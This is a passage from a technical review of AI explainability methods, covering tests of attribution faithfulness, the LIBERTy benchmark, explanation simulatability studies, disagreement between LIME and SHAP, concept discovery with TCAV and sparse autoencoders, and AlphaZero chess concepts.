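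Without retraining, the result depends on what replaces the removed units. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement. Even with a fixed replacement, the scores can mislead. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a deliberately absurd attribution called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on existing measures. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised the insertion score directly and found that even black images with no content can make a classifier highly confident. A high insertion score therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier used the same evidence in the original picture.

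Tests of explanations need some adjustments for language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time, over 20 steps, and records how often the predicted class flips. Using the change in probability instead would favour an attribution method that zeroes tokens and measures that same change.

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they conflict, since a method that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another. One reason to test explanations against the effects of concepts is that this involves rewriting the text, which keeps it closer to ordinary language than deleting words does.

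### Getting the order of effects right

Gat and colleagues proposed order-faithfulness as a minimum requirement for explanations. If an explanation ranks one change above another, the first must have the larger causal effect on the model's output. The explanation's numbers don't have to match the sizes of the effects.

Suppose that five more years of experience would raise a job applicant's score by 0.20, a different previous job by 0.10, and a change of gender by 0.02. One explanation estimates these effects at 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. The estimates are far too high, but all three pairs are in the right order. Another explanation gives 0.18, 0.03 and 0.05, which is much closer to the true values, but it wrongly puts gender above the previous job, so only two of the three pairs are in the right order. An auditor who wanted to rank the changes by their effect would do better with the first explanation.

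Gat and colleagues prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if the counterfactuals give the right effect on average, while a method that only analyses existing data can be misled by an unrecorded cause. A language model's rewrites may not give the right effect on average.

LIBERTy, the benchmark by Toker and colleagues, tests this. Its reference texts come from a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each concept from its causes and some random noise. The researchers make each pair of texts as follows:

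1. Draw values for the concepts. In the data on job applicants, for example, gender influences education and work experience, which in turn influence the applicant's quality.
2. Have GPT-4o write a text with these values, using a randomly chosen template and a persona with details such as motivations and skills.
3. Change one concept and recalculate everything it influences, keeping the noise, the template and the persona the same.
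4. Have GPT-4o write the new text. Its sampling is switched off, so chance adds no further differences.

The reference effect is the difference between the explained model's outputs on the two texts. LIBERTy contains about 3,200 such pairs of texts in three datasets: interviews with nurses for predicting workplace violence, medical forum posts for detecting diseases, and personal statements for screening job applicants. Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three small models (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the data and gave Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o only instructions.

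The table shows the main methods that don't need the explained model's internals. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons ordered correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Average error (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness | Order-faithfulness for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, with an encoder trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
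| Matching on general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Even the best method puts about a quarter of the comparisons in the wrong order, and rewriting does no better than guessing.

But LIBERTy may favour matching. The texts available for matching came from the same process as the reference texts, which wouldn't be true of a real company's applications. The reference effects are also total effects, so changing an applicant's gender may also change their education and experience, by amounts that only the equations determine. The researchers gave the rewriting model a list of the concepts that could change, but it had no information about the amounts.

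Toker and colleagues also report that proprietary language models respond less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to. Their data support this only partly. The table shows how much the models' predicted probabilities moved in total when one concept changed:

| Concept changed | Three trained models | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | True effect in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
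| Race, job applicants | 0.52–0.74 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Gender, job applicants | 0.36–0.43 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Age, job applicants | 0.50–0.61 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Race, nurses | 0.35–0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Headache, patients | 0.40–0.53 | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| General weakness, patients | 0.38–0.51 | 0.33 | 0.22 | – |

In the data on job applicants, Llama, whose weights are public, responded about as weakly as GPT-4o, the only proprietary model. GPT-4o also responded more than any other model to the race of nurses. Both models had relatively small responses to headaches and general weakness too, and no developer would try to suppress those responses. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that neither model had learned from data in which these concepts had strong effects.

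### Predicting the answers to new questions

Explanations in words rarely give numbers to compare with an effect, so Chen and colleagues introduced counterfactual simulatability to test them.

They measure two things. Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that are right, counting only the questions that the explanation allows the reader to answer. If it settles eight of ten questions and the reader gets six of them right, precision is 0.75. Generality is

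1 − the average similarity between two questions that the explanation settles.

"Humans do not consume meat" is a more general explanation than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a wider variety of questions. A general explanation can still be wrong, and Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between generality and precision.

Precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions about facts. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure detects bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more informative.

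A reader can't predict the exact wording of a summary or an essay, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) has the reader infer a range of possible outputs and counts the prediction as right if the actual output falls within that range.

To see how much explanations improve people's predictions, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it:

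| Follow-up question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantifier, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by a language model (average for three models) | 53% | 53% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two points comes from about 700 predictions in each condition. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of the gain would be about 2.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The type of question made far more difference than the explanation did.

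Language models acting as readers gained much more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These readers could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model agreed with them only about 60% of the time. But in Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, so researchers who replace people with a language model need to check the agreement each time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues' favourable results for self-explanations came only from tests with models as readers, and people might benefit less.

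### Whether people make better decisions

With explanations, the average confidence of Hong and Roth's volunteers rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy barely changed. Seeing a question for the second time may have contributed to the rise in confidence, but the explanations clearly misled some volunteers. One read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of relying too much on a convincing detail that doesn't determine the model's answer.

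A convincing explanation can make people accept a wrong decision, and overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 85% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a success, she is right 80% of the time. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 82%, but she catches only 30% of the model's errors instead of 60%. A useful study therefore has to include wrong decisions and report separately how often people accept them. The same applies to tests of uplift, which compare investigators with and without a tool.

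There is little direct evidence on whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. Sarpong and Commey note that studies with experts doing their real work remain rare. Such studies are expensive and often too small to detect an effect. For now, a high fidelity score is not enough to conclude that an explanation will help a doctor or loan officer catch errors.

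### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same decision, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most were concerned when the methods gave different top features, ranked them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature such as bankruptcy counted for or against a loan. They didn't mind if only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

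Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. LIME and Kernel SHAP were the only two that need nothing but queries. The amount of disagreement varied widely:

- On data about criminal defendants, with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders.
- On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
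- On photographs divided into large regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top regions.

Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features, so the choice of units matters here too. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of responses either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no answer.

Later studies also find partial agreement. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features for a credit-risk system, but the feature LIME ranked first, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found six shared features in the top ten on a dataset of German credit applicants. The credit-risk figures describe the system as a whole, and agreement on a single applicant could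 be lower.

Much of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey suggest four steps for anyone faced with it:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same units.
2. Compare what each puts in place of a removed unit.
3. Run both with more samples to see how much of the difference is chance. On the same inputs, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's.
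4. Treat the disagreement as real only if it survives the first three steps.

Querying the model again can often settle any remaining disagreement between explanations. If home ownership matters most in one explanation and income in another, the explainer can change each in turn and see which alters the decision. This also avoids using attributions to predict how the decision would change, which Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows to be unreliable.

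*XALIGN* (2026) argues that agreement between methods is some evidence that a result isn't a quirk of one technique, but agreement doesn't prove the result right. Two methods that delete single words will both miss a concept expressed in several places. A model's owner can also train it so that different methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Popoola and Sheppard warn that owners can make a model's explanations misleading, so auditors need to test the deployed model on inputs they choose themselves and not rely on explanations alone.

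### The proxy problem

Every test that compares an explanation with the model's behaviour requires the model's output on a changed input. But an auditor who can change the input and run the model can report the result directly, and has less need for an explanation. Explanations would be most valuable where nobody can run the comparison. For example, an applicant can't supply the CV she would have had as a man, and an investigator can't replay an agent's run if it depended on a website that has since changed.

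When researchers can't check a method's explanations, they have to assume that a method that does well in cases they can check will also do well in the others. Toker and colleagues could measure their methods' errors because they had generated both texts in every counterfactual pair, and they note that such counterfactuals are unavailable in real-world settings.

The assumption can fail even between two cases that researchers can check. For example, rewriting did better than matching on short restaurant reviews but worse on LIBERTy's longer texts.

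Researchers can reduce the risk by testing on cases that closely resemble the one they can't run. If the case is an incident with an AI agent, for example, they could test explanations of replayable runs that have a similar length and use the same tools, and check whether the explanations become less accurate as the runs get longer or involve more outside services. If accuracy falls steadily, they have reason to trust the explanation of the incident less. If accuracy stays the same, they still have to assume that whatever made the incident impossible to replay doesn't also make it harder to explain.

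## Where the concepts in an explanation come from

Query access is enough to test whether a concept affects a decision, but the explainer must think of the concept first. People or language models can write a list of candidates. Researchers can also describe each input as a combination of standard patterns from a dictionary, or search a model's activations for concepts it may have learned.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
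|---|---|---|---|
| Written list | Knowledge of the task | Named concepts | Leaves out whatever nobody thought of |
| Input dictionary | An input and a set of patterns | The few patterns that best add up to the input | Doesn't work on raw text |
| Activations | A model's internal numbers for many inputs | Directions, most of which still need names | Names can be wrong, and results vary between runs |

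### Written lists and what they leave out

A language model can propose concepts for a task in one query, as in UnCLE, and the concepts are readable because they start out as words. Some will be useless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that language models suggested concepts such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report" for pictures of skin lesions. A reader can delete these from the list, but a missing concept is much harder to notice.

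Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, calculated what a missing concept costs. They studied concept bottleneck models, which predict an outcome only from a fixed list of concepts, but the same calculation applies to a person who uses a list to predict another model's decisions. It assumes that the concepts follow normal distributions and that the outcome is "yes" when a weighted sum of them, plus some noise, is above zero. The best possible predictor that uses only the listed concepts then has an accuracy of

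1/2 + (1/π) arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)].

- T₁ is the signal in the listed concepts.
- T₂ is positive if the missing concepts tend to push the outcome the same way as the listed ones, and negative if they push against them.
- T₃ is the part of the missing signal that one can infer from the listed concepts.
- T₄ is the part that one can't infer, and σ² is the noise.

Suppose a hiring model gives equal weight to experience, which is on the list, and recent training, which isn't. Let T₁ and T₄ + σ² both equal 1. If experience and recent training are unrelated, T₂ and T₃ are zero and the accuracy is 75%. If experienced applicants tend to have done less training recently, with T₂ = −0.5 and T₃ = 0.25, the accuracy falls to 65%. If they tend to have done more, with T₂ = 0.5 and T₃ = 0.25, the accuracy rises to 81%.

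The third case is the most misleading for an explainer. The predictions are better than in the other two, but the best predictor gives experience a weight of 1.5 when its true weight is 1, because the weight also reflects the effect of training. Good predictions therefore don't show that a list is complete.

A missing concept can also make two listed concepts seem to contradict each other, which Parisini and colleagues call concept frustration. In their example, someone who believes the Earth is flat navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. Diving towards the centre of the Earth shortens both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

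Parisini and colleagues looked for this effect in a model that detects sarcastic headlines. Positive and negative sentiment rarely occur together, but strong sentiment goes with both. The researchers compared the model's concepts with directions that another method had found in the same activations without a list. The contradiction between positive and negative sentiment shrank when they added the strength of sentiment to the list. They got a similar result for telling gulls from terns. This is weak evidence that the method can reveal gaps in a list, because both p-values were 0.049, from ten overlapping splits of the data, and the researchers already knew which concept was missing. The comparison also requires activations, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model.

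### Describing the input with a dictionary

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, introduced DictXAI, which treats an input as a sum of patterns from a dictionary. For images, these might be short strokes at different angles. The method has three steps:

1. Find the coefficients α₁, …, α_K that minimise ½‖Σ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σ|αⱼ|, where d₁, …, d_K are the patterns. The first term makes the patterns add up to something close to the input x. The second pushes most coefficients to zero, as LASSO does in LIME.
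2. Put whatever is left over into a residual, d₀ = x − Σ αⱼdⱼ. The patterns and the residual together equal x exactly, so the model's output for their sum is still f(x).
3. Attribute the output to the patterns. The simplest way is occlusion, which gives pattern j the score f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ).

Occlusion is leave-one-out applied to patterns. Both occlusion and Shapley values computed on the patterns need only queries to the model. Schnake and colleagues also describe versions that need the model's internals. One uses gradients, and another, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score backwards through the network.

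If subtracting the residual d₀ from the input changes the output a lot, the dictionary probably lacks a pattern that matters. Checking this takes only one extra query.

The patterns used in an explanation can come from a formula, from training on similar data, or from laboratory measurements, such as the spectra of known microbes. Patterns from a formula have a built-in meaning, such as an angle or a width, but may fit the data less well. On handwritten digits, about 10,000 formula patterns had almost twice the reconstruction error of 800 learned patterns.

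Schnake and colleagues used DictXAI on a network that classifies the QRS complex in electrocardiograms as narrow (85 milliseconds or less) or wide (105 milliseconds or more). The QRS complex is the spike in the trace as the heart's main chambers contract. The network classified 95% of the test recordings correctly. An ordinary attribution highlighted the tallest parts of the trace, which doesn't explain how the network distinguishes narrow from wide. DictXAI used a dictionary of 300,000 wave shapes and described each ten-second recording with at most 150 of them. The network seemed to detect wide complexes and to output "narrow" if it detected none.

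If this explanation is right, noise should push the answer towards "narrow" by hiding the wide complexes. Moderate noise did so, but extreme noise reversed the effect. A poor recording could therefore make a patient with a heart problem look healthy. The researchers computed the attributions by relevance propagation, which requires access to the model's internals, but anyone able to query the model could have run the noise test.

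They also tested whether a dictionary can isolate a spurious pattern. They added a mark, such as a horizontal stripe, to every training image of the digit 6, so that a classifier could recognise a 6 by its mark. Then they identified the dictionary patterns whose attributions overlapped most with the mark, removed them from the training images, and trained a new classifier. On test images where every digit was equally likely to have the mark, the new classifier came within 0.7 percentage points of one trained on clean images, for all three kinds of mark they tried. Because the procedure used the mark's exact location, the test shows that DictXAI can separate a known flaw from the digit but doesn't show whether it would reveal an unknown one.

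DictXAI requires inputs of a fixed size, and larger inputs can need vastly more patterns. It also doesn't yet work on raw text, because one can't subtract part of a concept from a sentence, so it can't be used for most questions about language models.

### Testing a chosen concept inside the model

Researchers treat a network's activations for one input as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept may then correspond to a direction in that space. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which finds the direction for a concept that the user chooses:

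1. Collect images that show the concept, such as stripes, and random images for comparison.
2. Record the network's activations for both sets at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v that is perpendicular to its boundary and points towards the striped images is the concept activation vector.
4. For an image x with activations a, compute S(x) = ∇h(a) · v, where h is the network's score for a class such as "zebra". S(x) measures how fast the score rises as the activations move in the direction of stripes.
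5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra images, the score is 0.8. Users repeat the procedure with different random images to check that the result isn't due to chance. The score doesn't depend on the size of S(x), so a concept that barely affects any image can still score 1. The score also describes a whole class, so to explain one decision, the explainer would look at S(x) for that image.

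TCAV needs activations and gradients, and the user must collect the example images by hand. If most of the striped images also show grass, the concept vector may partly represent grass. The user also chooses which concepts to test, so TCAV, like a written list, misses any concept the user didn't think of.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers find the directions first and name them afterwards. Many single neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept represented by a direction instead of a single neuron. Each input contains only a few of these concepts, so it should be possible to write the network's activations on that input as a sum of a few of the many directions.

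An SAE is a small network that learns to do this. For activations a, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc) and â = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|.

The first term makes â a good reconstruction of a, and the second, a penalty, keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z, a design called TopK. SAEs are similar to DictXAI, but they describe activations instead of inputs, and they learn to compute the coefficients in one step.

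Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. At the layer they chose, the classifier has 768 activations for each token, while the SAE has 6,144 features, of which 8 can be active at once. One feature responded to statistics from sports events, and the classifier usually, and correctly, labelled articles that activated it "Sports". Their tool can also rank features by their relevance to a particular error, such as mistaking technology articles for business ones, which gives a developer a starting point for finding the cause.

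To name a feature, researchers usually show a language model some inputs that activate it strongly and some that don't, and ask what distinguishes them. To check the answer, they can have a language model mark which other inputs fit the description, then compare the marks with the feature's activity. De Santis and colleagues paid about 2 cents to name each feature of an image classifier and 14 cents to mark up to about 1,000 images for it. They treat the names only as hypotheses. Some of their names for skin-lesion features referred to skin tone, perhaps because GPT-4.1 had over-interpreted the highlighting on the example images.

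De Santis and colleagues then compared concepts from a network's own activations with concepts from language models' lists. For each kind of concept, they trained a new classifier that used about five concepts per decision. These were its accuracies:

| Images | Original network | Concepts from its activations | Best result with a language model's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
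| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The comparison suggests that the lists left out information the original networks used. Part of the gap may also come from differences in how the methods marked concepts in images. Accuracy can be misleading too. In one earlier method, the concept labels revealed the image's class, and random words worked as well as real concepts.

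### How reliable the features are

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers once hoped would find the features a model really uses, can learn different features depending on their random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in these values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the space the features cover together is more reproducible, so that space may matter more than the individual features.

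The features also depend on the size of the SAE. A broad feature in a small SAE may split into narrower ones in a larger SAE, and a narrow feature may absorb part of a broad one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example using SAEs trained on Google's gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns texts into vectors. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature responded to almost everything beginning with "a", including 96% of inputs beginning with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the closest equivalent responded to only 24% of the "ab" inputs, because another feature covered most of them. Someone who had named the broad feature "begins with a" would wrongly conclude that most "ab" inputs did not begin with "a".

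Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, some features were far more common than others. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

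On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which they fixed one part at random values or kept it close to them. The altered SAEs did about as well on three standard tests. They scored 0.87 for interpretability (ordinary SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 for detecting known concepts (against 0.72), and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour (against 0.72). High scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found real features.

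The partly random SAEs still learned a lot, so the results don't show that SAE features are meaningless. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so training could determine up to 36% of its squared length. Other comparisons with random directions favour ordinary SAEs. In *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studied a model of patients' disease histories, random directions left 67% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 0.2% for an SAE. Simple rules also described the SAE's features better than the random directions, with a score of 0.70 compared with 0.22. But the model's own units, counted as active only above a threshold, were even easier to describe, with a score of 0.75.

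Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer the most detailed defence of SAEs. They prove that if activations are sums of a few fixed "atomic" features, then under certain conditions larger SAEs should recover more of these features, starting with the most common. They then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. 26% to 59% of directions matched between SAEs trained on different data, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method.

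This doesn't necessarily conflict with Paulo and Belrose's result. Common features were more likely to persist, and an SAE with 131,000 features probably contains a much larger share of rare ones than an SAE with 4,096. The two studies also used different models. Even a feature that every SAE finds may not affect the model's decisions, so an experiment is still needed to check whether it does.

Rare features can also switch off when a text is paraphrased, which matters to anyone who tests explanations by rewriting text. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, focusing on features that were active on between 0.5% and 5% of the activations. When they paraphrased a text, these features stayed active only 47% of the time. The cause is that a TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features. In one case, a paraphrase that kept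 the sentence's meaning moved a feature from 128th, the last place that counted, to 155th.

Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a text's active features above the cut-off in its paraphrases. This raised the figure from 47% to 56%. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model, where the features were already fairly stable, and there was essentially no improvement on a Gemma model.

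Raising k, the number of features an SAE can use at once, can fix one problem but worsen another. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg raised k in their smaller SAEs, the broad "a" feature no longer broke up. But when Huang and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from about 65% to 50%. The studies used different models, so it isn't clear whether one setting would avoid both problems.

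### Turning a feature into an experiment

An outsider can't switch a feature on or off inside a closed model, but can test the concept that the feature suggests. For the feature that responded to sports statistics, this takes four steps:

1. Name it, for example "statistics from a sports event".
2. Detect it by having a language model mark which articles contain such statistics. If the marks don't match the feature's activity, the name is wrong or too vague.
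3. Edit an article to remove the statistics and keep everything else.
4. Measure how much more the classifier's probability for "Sports" changes than it does after a paraphrase.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that once a concept has a name, anyone can look for it directly in the data, without the activations. An unreliable feature then leads to a wasted experiment instead of a false explanation. But a failed experiment doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the feature. The name may be slightly wrong, or the classifier may be able to recognise a sports article from the teams' names without the statistics.

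### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues explain the conflicting results on SAEs by arguing that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. By "unknown", they mean that the researcher couldn't have said beforehand which concept would answer the question, even if the concept is familiar.

The disappointing results come from tasks with known concepts. In one study of 113 such tasks, including whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the original activations. In another, with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than an SAE. Prompting was also better than an SAE at making a model talk about a chosen subject. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority after results like these. Peng, Movva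 and colleagues aren't surprised that SAEs did worse at detection, because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations.

Their main example of success is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and others introduced in 2025 to find out which concepts in a set of texts predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline:

1. Turn each text into a vector with an embedding model, and train an SAE on the vectors.
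2. Select the features that best predict the outcome, for example with LASSO.
3. Have a language model name these features. Each name gives a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks.

Peng, Movva and colleagues report that this SAE-based method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, including asking a language model directly, and that people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

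An explainer could use the explained model's decisions as the outcome, which requires only queries. The features would still come from the embedding model's activations, so they show what that model distinguishes, and the selection shows which of these distinctions predict the explained model's decisions. A feature can predict decisions without influencing them, so the explainer still needs to edit the concept in the input and query the explained model again. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) rules out some of these non-influential features earlier by selecting features that still predict the outcome after controlling for researcher-specified variables, such as an applicant's years of experience.

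Two related methods compare language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies SAEs to models' responses, which works even for closed models. It found, for example, that Grok-4 asked users for more context much more often than GPT-5 did. *BehaviorBox* (2025) also gives the SAE the probabilities that the models assign to each word, which many closed models don't provide. It found that the larger of two OLMo models was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

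An SAE trained on the explained model's own activations, like the one for the news classifier, can reveal distinctions that an embedding model may ignore, such as the post headers in LIME's newsgroup example. But only someone with access to the internals can train such an SAE, and some of its features may still be hard to interpret. When Kerrigan and colleagues had five PhD students try their tool, some said they couldn't make sense of certain features or reproduce the features' behaviour with their own texts.

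The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the results that Peng, Movva and colleagues discuss, but those studies also differed in their tasks and in the methods they compared. They also mention newer studies in which SAEs do well with known concepts. Their better argument is that an explainer can test any concept an SAE produces. Testing protects against false concepts, but it won't reveal ones the SAE missed. SAEs tend to find common features first, so an SAE, like a person, might miss a rare concept that decided an unusual case.

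## Whether outside explanations need concepts found inside the model

Someone who can only query a model has to describe what matters to it in concepts that people already have. This leads to an argument that outside explanations can't stand on their own:

1. People state explanations in concepts, such as an applicant's gender.
2. An explanation misleads if its concepts don't match the distinctions the model makes.
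3. A model may make distinctions for which people have no concept.
4. Only the model's internals can reveal those distinctions.

If all four premises are true, an outsider's explanation can be wrong in a way that no outsider could discover.

The first premise is true of most useful explanations, but a very narrow explanation can work without concepts. For example, "Renaming max and min to a and b prevents Gemma's mistake" is a claim about two exact texts. People need a concept, such as "names that suggest a range", only to apply the explanation to other scripts.

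The second premise is true when people use an explanation to predict new cases. Swapping the applicants' genders changed GPT-3.5's choice of nurse, whether or not GPT-3.5 has a single internal concept of gender. But a familiar word can lead people to assume too much about what the model will do next. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017. The neuron's activity matched people's judgements of sentiment reasonably well, but Hewitt and colleagues expect it to differ systematically from the human concept.

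People can also explain a model's decision with a distinction that the model lacks. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Gemma-3-27B for the best small model to build a chatbot. Gemma recommended MiniLM, which turns text into vectors and can't write replies. When the researchers added that the chatbot must answer in natural language, Gemma still recommended a model that can't write. This one edit was enough to rule out the explanation that Gemma had briefly forgotten what a chatbot does, because a reminder would then have helped.

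Queries can also uncover distinctions that few people would have listed, which counts against the fourth premise. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma, asked for a script about the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. The charity story disappeared when they replaced "Crew" with "Fans". The researchers interpret this to mean that a specific group of recipients makes Gemma read "gave" as a donation, while a vague one doesn't. Establishing this would take more swaps, but none would require access to Gemma's activations.

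### Chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn

The best evidence for the third premise comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its activations for concepts that human players lack:

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late.
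2. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it chose, z⁺, with those along continuations it rejected, z⁻. They looked for a direction v with few non-zero entries such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid.
3. They kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. After training on examples of a concept, it had to choose the final version's move more often in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
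4. They kept only directions that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's own games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

They also compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. In one late layer, the activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the positions themselves spanned almost equal numbers (728 and 730). This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games lack, but the number of dimensions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

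Four of the world's top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each test had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's gain was just one more puzzle solved. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so some of the improvement could have come from general practice at finding AlphaZero's kind of move.

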